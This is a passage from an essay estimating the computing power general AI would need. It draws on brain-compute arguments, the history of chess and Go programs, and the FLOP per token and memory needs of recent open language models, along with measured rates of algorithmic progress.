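Games are a favourable case for this argument. Their programmers knew what they wanted to show and could see at once whether a trick had worked, but nobody has yet written the program that a 1995 PC would have to run. Chess programs kept getting stronger on unchanged hardware for decades. Modern game engines are also demanding because they have to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, while a mind may not have to produce a fixed amount of output.

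Cannell has a broader reason to doubt that there is a method that needs much less computing. Evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several distant lineages, and AI researchers arrived at neural networks too, so a method that was many orders of magnitude better would have to be very hard to find. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Ngo that he expects the dominant method to change again if the world lasts long enough. He recalled that neural networks were not prominent in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, held not many years before they took over the field.

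Cannell's evidence from evolution is good evidence about what slow, parallel parts can do, since every animal brain is made of them. It is weaker evidence about what a fast serial processor could do, because evolution never produced one.

### Byrnes's odds

Byrnes accepts none of Cannell's objections in full, but he lowered his odds a little after Cannell read a draft. His final estimate was a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 would be enough for general intelligence at human speed, three years after the method became widely known.

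He worries most that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses. Their systems could still work without it, but would need many orders of magnitude more computation, and researchers might not find it for years. His next worry is problems that he or everybody has failed to think of, followed by the possibility that his argument about memory is confused and a machine really does need 10 to 100 TB. He is less worried that people will get stuck with a needlessly complicated program in which one small part does all the useful work, because he expects somebody to find that part within three years.

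Others have since disagreed with his figures for the brain. The AI researcher Davidad argued for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would put the brain at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 would then run at less than a thousandth of human speed, unless a program could do the same work in far fewer operations than the brain.

In June 2024 Byrnes said that he stood by his odds. Understanding the value of spare capacity had mostly changed his reason for doubting them. He had suspected that Cannell knew something he didn't, but now he worried specifically that memory bandwidth might be a huge constraint after all. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo emulators, which has no bearing on how much an adult knows.

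His odds for a gaming PC of 2033 are only ten points higher, at 85%, although that machine should be several times faster and has to reach only a fifth of human speed. So he seems to think that if he is wrong, it is probably by a very large factor. That fits the argument about memory, where the main alternatives to his figure of 100 GB are at least a hundred times larger.

His 75% still looks somewhat high. The RTX 4090's peak speed is slightly below his own ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and its memory holds a quarter of his revised upper estimate for the brain, so he is right only if some program needs less speed and memory than those upper limits. He has reasonable arguments that one exists, but a 25% chance of failure seems low when people also might not find it within three years.

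### Rules on computing hardware

Governments could try to prevent dangerous AI by monitoring large data centres or restricting the sale of advanced chips. If dangerous AI can run on one gaming PC, monitoring data centres won't be enough. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by the time Byrnes wrote in 2023, apparently mostly to individuals. It makes no difference here whether a 286 would also be enough, because nobody could keep track of all the gaming PCs anyway.

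A limit on the power of single computers would have to be very low, because people can connect many small ones. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level thought to be dangerous. If that level is one RTX 4090, the limit would be about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would make many ordinary laptops illegal. Roughly six Raspberry Pi 4s, cheap hobby computers the size of a bank card, would reach it. According to the essay, stopping production of fast chips would probably be easier than collecting those already sold, because chip factories need rare and specialised equipment, while a ban on existing chips might just create a black market.

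Control would be easier if Cannell is right about memory. Anyone who needed more than 400 graphics cards to run one mind would have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on them and find a building with enough electricity and cooling.

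## Chess and Go, where the requirement is known

People once argued about how fast a computer would have to be to beat the world chess champion, much as they now do about general intelligence. Computers have since won, so we can compare the forecasts with the computing speed the winning programs used.

A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for some number of half-moves, called plies. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that weighs things like pieces and pawn structure. Then it works backwards to find the move that leads to the best result if both sides play well. Programmers usually measure a program's speed in positions per second and its strength by its Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

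### The forecast of 1990

Deep Thought, the strongest chess machine of its day, examined 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600. Its builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, planned a successor that would examine a billion. They expected a rating of about 3400, 500 points above the highest that Kasparov, who was already champion, had reached. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other improvements it might win as early as 1992. Kasparov told them that a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.)

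The forecast came from a rule that programmers had noticed in the 1970s. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points and required searching about six times as many positions. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore allows nearly four more plies, or about 800 points.

Kasparov was only 300 points ahead of Deep Thought, so by the same rule a machine 15 times as fast, examining about 11 million positions a second, should have equalled him. This estimate was far too low. In 1996 he beat the first version of IBM's Deep Blue 4–2, although it examined 50 to 100 million positions a second.

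Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the machine's average speed in the match as 126 million positions a second. Its designers had more than doubled the number of chess chips, but they had spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. The 1990 plan had called for eight times the speed that proved enough to win. However, the rule behind that plan underestimated the speed that a machine with too little chess knowledge would need.

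Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, guessed that a single chip examining 30 million positions a second might let a desktop PC or even a laptop beat the world champion. That was a quarter of Deep Blue's speed, but still far more than was needed. Around 2001 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, went through Deep Blue's 1997 games against Kasparov with the program Fritz on his laptop, and was shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

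ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that the program won a tournament in Argentina that year on a phone with a 528 MHz processor. It scored 9.5 out of 10 against a field that included grandmasters, and HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* gives its performance rating as 2938. It reportedly examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Both sources come from companies that were selling the program. Ten games against players weaker than Kasparov don't prove that it would have beaten him, but it was clearly in the same range.

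### Why programs came to need fewer positions

A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so a full search 12 plies deep would examine about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions. Programs skip most of these by using alpha-beta pruning. If a move loses the queen to one reply, the program can reject it without examining the other replies. Pruning saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first, but if it tends to examine the best moves first, each ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 38, and 12 plies take about 2 × 10⁹ positions.

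Another old method deals with searches that stop in the middle of an exchange. A program that stops just after capturing a knight may count the knight as won, even though the opponent is about to recapture. So programs follow captures until the position is quiet. According to Hsu, this makes a program examine two to four times as many positions, but it helps as much as searching four plies deeper, which would take up to a thousand times as many.

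Deep Blue used both methods. Later programs gained much of their advantage by pruning more aggressively. In null-move pruning, the program tests what happens if the side to move passes. If a shallow search shows that side still doing so well that the opponent would never have allowed the position, the program drops the line. Modern programs also search less deeply into moves that look unpromising. They sometimes miss something and have to search deeper overall to make up for it, but the savings multiply with every ply. If pruning cut the growth in positions from a factor of six per ply to three, a 12-ply search would examine about 4,000 times fewer positions.

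Deep Blue's designers knew about null-move pruning and left it out because they had seen too little evidence that it was safe. Campbell and colleagues later accepted that pruning might have improved the search significantly. They also estimated that the 480 chips worked together at only about 8 to 12% efficiency.

A program that evaluates positions more accurately doesn't have to search as far ahead. In early tests, a hardware fault slowed one of Deep Blue's chips to about the speed of the best PC programs, in positions per second. The chip still won all ten games against two of them, which suggests that its evaluation was much better. But it also did more computation per position. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position.

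Programmers set most of the weights for Deep Blue's 8,000 or so features by hand. The earlier Deep Thought had used learning in a small way, adjusting about 120 weights to match the moves in 900 games between masters. In 2020 Stockfish, the leading free program, adopted a small neural network trained on a huge number of scored positions to evaluate the board. Moving one piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last result instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

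### A modern program at the speed of old hardware

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers. "Overhang" is existing computing power that nobody yet has the programs to use well. Hippke chose Stockfish 8, from 2016, which still had a handwritten evaluation function, so the results show what was possible without a neural network.

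His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), explains the method. A public rating list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke had it play at least 100 games against a copy with half the thinking time, and the score showed how many rating points the halving had lost. He repeated this until he had halved the time twelve times. These are some of the results.

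| Positions per move | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Speed matters much more to a slow program than to a fast one. Cutting the number of positions sixteenfold, from 17.5 million to 1.1 million, lost only 97 points, but the same sixteenfold cut from 68,000 lost about 900.

Kasparov's rating of about 2850 corresponds to roughly 83,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 20 to 40 billion per move, several hundred thousand times as many.

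In 2020 Hippke estimated that this level needs 68 million instructions a second, which a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 could manage. In 2021 he measured speeds more directly and moved the date to 1997. The earlier date seems to fit his figures better. Searching 83,000 positions per move at 22.5 seconds per move, the average pace on the rating list, requires about 3,700 positions a second. He gives 1,000 a second for a 1989 PC processor and 6,200 for a 1995 one. At three minutes per move, as in the Kasparov match, 460 a second would be enough, and even the 1989 processor was faster.

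One reason for caution is that Hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which almost no 486 had, though he thinks this makes only a small difference. Another is that the ratings come from games between programs, and nobody has tested the slowed-down Stockfish against grandmasters.

| Machine or forecast | Positions per second | How many times faster Deep Blue was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successor to Deep Thought, as planned in 1990 | 1 billion | 0.13 |
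| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | 1 |
| Hsu's 1999 guess for a desktop PC or laptop | 30 million | 4 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone, 2009 | reportedly under 20,000 | over 6,000 |
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, three minutes per move | about 460 | about 270,000 |

So a home computer from about 1995 was fast enough to match the best human at chess, though nobody at the time could have written the program. Yudkowsky suspects that such a computer might also be fast enough for general intelligence.

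Counting instructions instead of positions gives a similar ratio. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed about 8 trillion instructions a second to do Deep Blue's work, over 100,000 times Hippke's 68 million. But this ratio exaggerates how much programmers have learned since. Deep Blue's custom chips could do elaborate evaluation in almost no extra time, so its designers had little reason to save computation, and imitating special circuits on an ordinary processor is always slow.

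A comparison with the PC programs of 1997 is fairer. According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, they were rated only 2400 to 2500 and would have needed orders of magnitude more time to match the best humans. Hippke estimates that PC programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, and that Stockfish 8 could have reached it on PCs from roughly ten years earlier. He equates this to a 100- to 1,000-fold saving in computation.

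He guesses that better programs will never reduce the computing needed by more than a factor of 1,000 on such slow machines. But nobody has proved a limit, and programs are still improving. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, gained up to 20 points over the previous version, although a gain on modern hardware may not carry over to a 486.

### Better programs and cheaper hardware

Christiano, who had asked Hippke for more tests, used the measurements to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which Fritz won. He estimated that a modern program could have won with about 50 times less spending on computation, and that the old program on modern hardware could have won with far more than 1,000 times less.

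Both figures hold the playing strength fixed at Fritz's level. The amount of computation needed to play at that level fell by a factor of 50, while the price of computation fell by a factor of 1,000. Forecasting when people could afford a chess champion requires both figures, but only the factor of 50 is relevant to whether an estimate of the required speed was too high.

If we instead fix the strength at the 2015 level, better programs account for most of the improvement. The old programs gain so little from extra speed at high levels of play that almost no affordable amount of it would bring them to that strength.

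Hippke tried to measure this by running Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as version 13. Good home processors had become about 8 times faster in that time, and giving version 3 that advantage closed 30 to 50% of the gap in strength, depending on which ratings he used. He tested only very fast games.

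Eight years of work on Stockfish therefore saved almost as much computation as two decades of work did at Fritz's level. Programmers write for the computers they have, and some of their best ideas help only once a program can search deeply. It is therefore risky to quote a single figure for the computation saved by better programs.

### Go

In 1999 Hsu thought computers might remain far from playing Go well for some time. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for the game. Running a chess-style program on faster hardware would have helped very little.

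AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, solved both problems with neural networks. One network picked out a few plausible moves, and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind published the hardware that each version used to play. (A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.)

| Program | Hardware used to play | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips | beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
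| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | beat the 2016 version 100–0 |

The number of TPUs the program used fell to a twelfth in a year and a half, while the program became much stronger. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, plays well above professional level on one gaming graphics card.

AlphaGo Zero also shows how far learning can replace search. Its network had a rating of 3055 on DeepMind's scale when it chose moves without search, compared with 3144 for the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which ran on 176 graphics chips. Based on the network's published design, choosing a move this way takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a machine doing 10⁹ FLOP/s could play at nearly the 2015 version's level in about half a minute per move.

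A program with a high rating can still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15 with a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws. Kasparov had said in 1990 that the best players would beat machines by preparing for each machine's weaknesses. In chess this soon stopped working, but it worked against Go programs years after they had overtaken the best professionals.

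### From chess to science

In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any human. People used to think that chess and Go were very hard because playing them seems to take all of one's intelligence. He thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. In his view, an intelligence no greater than a crow's might outdo people at science if somebody designed it for the job.

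*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* offers a rough check. Byrnes thinks a neural network with fewer than 50 million weights can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. This compares their storage but not their speed. If a bee's synapses are about as active as Carlsmith assumes human ones are, they handle 100 million to 1 billion events a second. Stockfish 8 needs 68 million instructions a second to match Kasparov, which is somewhat below that range, and about 13 times as many to reach a rating of 3200, which is near the top of it.

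So Christiano's comparison roughly holds for Stockfish, although "much smaller" is an exaggeration. It fails for DeepMind's AlphaZero, the kind of program that Byrnes's check refers to. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, which together can do over 3 × 10¹⁴ simple operations a second at peak, hundreds of thousands of times more than the bee.

It is harder to infer anything about science from this. A chess program has the exact rules and can compute the result of any move in a fraction of a millionth of a second, whereas a scientist has to discover the rules, often through slow experiments. A chess program also needs almost no knowledge of the world, so the most serious objection to very small computers, that they can't store what a person knows, doesn't apply to chess.

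The comparison may also reflect how inefficiently people play chess more than how much computation chess needs. Evolution never selected anyone for playing it, so our brains probably use far more computation on it than necessary. Arithmetic is a more extreme case, since a 286 processor multiplies faster than any person, but this isn't taken as evidence that a 286 could do science. Chess and Go are good evidence that the effort a task takes us is a poor guide to the computation it needs, but weak evidence that a machine with about as much computing power as a crow's brain could be a scientist.

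Small chess programs also depended on large computers for their development. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games on processors thousands of times faster than those of 1995. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games, over a thousand times as many as the finished program needed to play. A programmer with only a 486 would have had great difficulty developing the chess program that a 486 could run.

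Like video game programmers, chess programmers could tell whether each change had helped. Even so, it took 12 years to get from Deep Blue to a phone that played about as well.

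## How much computation language models use

Language models are a better comparison for general intelligence than chess programs, because one model can write software, translate a letter and answer questions about medicine. Anyone can work out how much computation an open-weight model needs, because its developer publishes the complete trained network, which shows its size.

### Two operations per parameter

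A model's parameters are the numbers its developers adjust during training, mostly the weights described earlier. For every token the model reads or writes, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number that depends on the text and adds the product to a running total. The model therefore needs about two operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

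This rule leaves out the computation for comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Judging by GPT-3's published design, the comparisons add only about 3% at its maximum length of 2,048 tokens. If a network of the same design could read 100,000 tokens, the comparisons would take more computation than the calculations that use the parameters. Many newer models compare tokens in ways that need less computation, but the rule can still underestimate the total for very long texts.

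Most of the largest open models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains this design, known as a mixture of experts. Part of each layer consists of many small networks, the experts, and another small network chooses a few of them for each token.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The six idle experts contain the other 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers. Every token also uses the 1.7 billion parameters outside the experts. Mixtral needs as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters, but it needs memory for all 47 billion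 because the next token may go to different experts. According to the guide, it is about as good as Llama 2, an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters, which does over five times as much computation per token.

Published counts of active parameters aren't always comparable. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives two counts for one model, 3.31 billion and 3.75 billion. The higher count includes the table that converts each incoming token into a list of numbers. The computer looks up one row of this table per token without doing any multiplication, so the lower count is the right one for estimating computation.

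### An example with a known size

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion for the open-weight model of that name. At two operations per active parameter, the model needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Generating 20 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people speak, takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 500 times less than the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain.

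At its peak, an RTX 4090 has enough arithmetic speed to run Mistral Large 4 at about 800 tokens a second, but its 24 GB of memory is much too small to hold the model. Even at four bits per parameter, about as far as developers usually compress a model, Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB.

A hypothetical card with the same bandwidth and enough memory would read the 26 GB of active parameters in 0.026 seconds, so it could write about 38 tokens a second. If the parameters had to come from the PC's main memory over the 32 GB per second link, the rate would fall to about one token a second. The rate might be slightly higher because the parameters that every token uses could stay on the card.

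Memory capacity is therefore the main obstacle to running this model on a gaming PC, followed by bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is not an obstacle. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips.

Other recent models have similar proportions. The last two columns of the table are based on four bits per parameter and exclude the working memory a model needs for the text.

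| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | FLOP per token | Size in memory | RTX 4090 cards needed to hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model for Indian languages | 3.3 billion | 32 billion | 7 × 10⁹ | 16 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6 billion | 119 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 60 GB | 3 |
| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | 375 billion | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 188 GB | 8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 1.05 trillion | 10¹¹ | 525 GB | 22 |
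| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 550 GB | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,400 GB | 59 |

Real files are somewhat larger. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, and according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the four-bit version is a 626 GB download.

Developers choose these proportions partly because data centres serve many users at once. The users share one stored copy of the model, and therefore the cost of its memory, but each user's tokens need their own computation. Someone running a model at home for one person would prefer fewer total parameters, with more of them active. The large gap between memory and computation is therefore partly a result of selling tokens to many users, and it doesn't show that intelligence needs a terabyte of memory.

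### What these models can do

If people agreed that one of these models was generally intelligent, the FLOP/s it uses would be an upper bound on what general intelligence needs, and a much more certain one than any estimate based on neurons. For Mistral Large 4, the bound would be about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fortieth of an RTX 4090's peak.

Open models are now fairly close to the best closed ones on some tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model, which has only 23 billion active parameters, beats one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools. It does much worse than the closed models on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problems. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many tests. Closed models released since are stronger. Shivam reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI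 race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* that Ergo beat several earlier models on Amazon's own test of software engineering but scored below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Computation per token predicts these results poorly. Terminal-Bench 4.0, part of an index compiled by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model can complete programming jobs by typing commands. Mistral reported scores of 41% for Mistral Large 4 and 21% for Kimi K3, which does twice as much computation per token. The October preview of Mistral Large 4 had scored 28%. Stanciuc attributes the increase to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which means training by rewarding successful attempts.

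The best-known measure of the leading models comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons in the original plot doubled every four months.

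In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR, whose staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Developers can easily reward a model for writing a program that runs or getting a sum right, but rewarding it for choosing a good research question is much harder.

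A longer horizon is also hard to translate into ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for the models than tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

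Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured this way greatly exaggerate what models do at work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of job that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. He thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. That is plausible, though workplace data have a similar problem, because employees choose which jobs to give to a model.

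None of this settles how much computation general intelligence needs, partly because people define it differently. Those who define it by a two-hour exam may think existing systems are close or already there, while Byrnes's standard is far higher. The strongest systems are also closed, their developers don't publish their sizes, and outsiders' estimates can be well off. Before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. After the release, HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* gave the figure as about 104 billion. The estimate was off by a factor of two even though the model's total size and number of experts were already public, and outsiders know neither for GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

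### How fast the computation falls

The computation needed for a fixed ability has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate depend heavily on what the researchers hold fixed.

The standard estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction, and fitted a formula that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. They found that the training computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold fall each year.

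To measure progress in solving problems rather than predicting text, Ho and another group put many different tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Some tests are too easy to distinguish today's models or too hard to distinguish old ones, but enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests to link them all. The group's estimate of the rate of progress was higher than the earlier work's, but broadly consistent with it.

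Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, got a much higher figure in December 2025. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he measured how fast the record for the least training computation used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's general index fell. The typical rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 60-fold. He described the analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes.

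Scher was measuring how little computation developers need to match an ability that existing models already have. They can save a great deal of computation by training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, but only because another developer has already trained the stronger model. His figure could therefore be right for catching up but far too high for the first system to reach a new ability.

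Two recent comparisons start from Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025. HKU SPACE reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for Kimi K3, a year later. Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model is 5.9 times as efficient as Kimi K2's at predicting documents and 19.6 times as efficient at predicting code. Over the 17 months between the releases of Kimi K2 and Ergo, that is a gain of about 3.5-fold a year for documents and 8-fold for code. Both comparisons are developers' claims about their own products, and Amazon's test texts are not public. Even so, the difference between documents and code suggests that one model can improve at quite different rates in different subjects.

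All these figures are for training. Two other measures come closer to the computation needed to run a model. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured ability per parameter. They trained a series of reference models and used them to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to equal a given open model. They divided that size by the open model's actual size to get its density. The highest density doubled about every three to three and a half months, so the parameters needed for a fixed ability fell at least tenfold a year.

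Developers have a commercial reason to improve density, because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. They therefore train small models on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Part of the improvement in density comes from using more computation in training so that the model needs less when it runs.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profits. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at competing prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

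| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | training computation for a given accuracy at predicting text | about 3-fold |
| Scher | training computation to catch up with a given index score | 16- to 60-fold |
| Amazon, Kimi K2 to Ergo | training computation for a given accuracy at predicting text | 3.5- to 8-fold |
| Xiao and colleagues | parameters for a given ability | at least 10-fold |
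| Gundlach and colleagues | running cost for a given score, without hardware and competition effects | about 3-fold |

Mistral Large 4 does about 20,000 times as many operations a second as a 1995 home computer could. If these rates continued, programmers would close that gap in nine years at threefold a year, or in less than four at 16-fold. Yudkowsky thought it might take centuries to get general intelligence onto a 1995 home computer, so either he was very pessimistic or the rates won't hold all the way down to that speed.

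There is good evidence that gains in training efficiency depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed inventions one at a time from small models and found that these inventions, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. At small scale, progress had been far slower than people assumed. Chess programs such as Stockfish show a similar pattern, since newer ones save much more computation at high levels of play than at low ones.

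### Ability on a gaming card

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) measures how long an ability takes to reach home computers. It compares the best open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card with the strongest models of any size. On several general tests, the small models matched the best score in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

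Epoch AI warns that the true delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests. Limited memory is another reason to expect weaknesses that tests may not reveal. A model on a 24 GB card can have at most about 48 billion parameters at four bits each, and fewer once some memory is set aside for the text being processed. It can't know as many obscure facts as a model with a trillion parameters, but it may be almost as good at reasoning about facts that the user supplies, which is closer to what Byrnes's argument about the gaming PC requires.

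The rate at which density improves gives a rough check on Epoch AI's result. Mistral Large 4 has about 30 times as many parameters as would comfortably fit on an RTX 4090. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, a model of equal ability would fit after about a year and a half. This probably overestimates the wait, because Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, which is usually weaker than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

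### Long reasoning and many agents

The computation needed for the best available performance has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Developers have been making their best models larger and having them write more before answering. They also run them as agents, which work through long jobs in many steps using tools such as a web browser, often with several copies working together.

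The effect on a single task can be very large. The table uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the figure for Mistral Large 4, and illustrative token counts.

| Work | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time for a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short answer | 200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02 seconds |
| An answer after long reasoning | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds |
| A hundred agents writing a million tokens each | 100 million | 10¹⁹ | nearly 3 hours |

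Long reasoning makes the answer take at least 250 times as much computation in this example. The user waits longer, but the computer doesn't need more FLOP/s to run the model. At 20 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens take 42 minutes. If a person solves the same problem in five minutes, the model has to generate 167 tokens a second to finish in the same time, which takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. So the speed needed to match a person depends on how many tokens the model uses on a problem, and an estimate based on reading or talking speed can be much too low.

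Running many agents at once raises the required FLOP/s. About 500 copies of Mistral Large 4, each generating 20 tokens a second, would together use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The copies could share one stored set of parameters, so the memory needed would grow much more slowly than the FLOP/s.

Amazon's figures for Ergo can be used to estimate how much computation a language model uses for real work. On one set of software tasks, Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 per task. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that the model reads and $3 per million that it writes. If the $1.41 is based on those prices, it pays for at most 1.41 million tokens, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that many operations in under three minutes. This estimate leaves out the computation used to compare tokens in long texts, which could make the total several times larger. Amazon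 also doesn't say how long a person would take over these tasks. Even so, the total is modest for a task that takes a computer about 14 minutes.

Better training can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses, a saving that parameter counts don't reflect. According to Stanciuc, Mistral Large 4 performs about as well as GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of programming agents while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Mistral says it made the model's most thorough reasoning mode 50% more efficient between October's preview and the release of the weights three weeks later.

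### Comparing models with people

Erdil estimated in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the leading models of early 2024 used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP per token. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. People type perhaps one word a second, so by this measure they produce thousands of times fewer words per operation than the models do.

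One explanation is that language, like chess, takes much less computation than the brain has available. Another is that producing words is only a small part of what the brain does. While a person types, the brain also sees, hears and controls the body, and it may consider many thoughts for each word it produces. Nobody knows what fraction of the brain's computation goes into the work a language model does, but if it is only a tenth, the gap between Mistral Large 4 and the brain shrinks from 500-fold to 50-fold.

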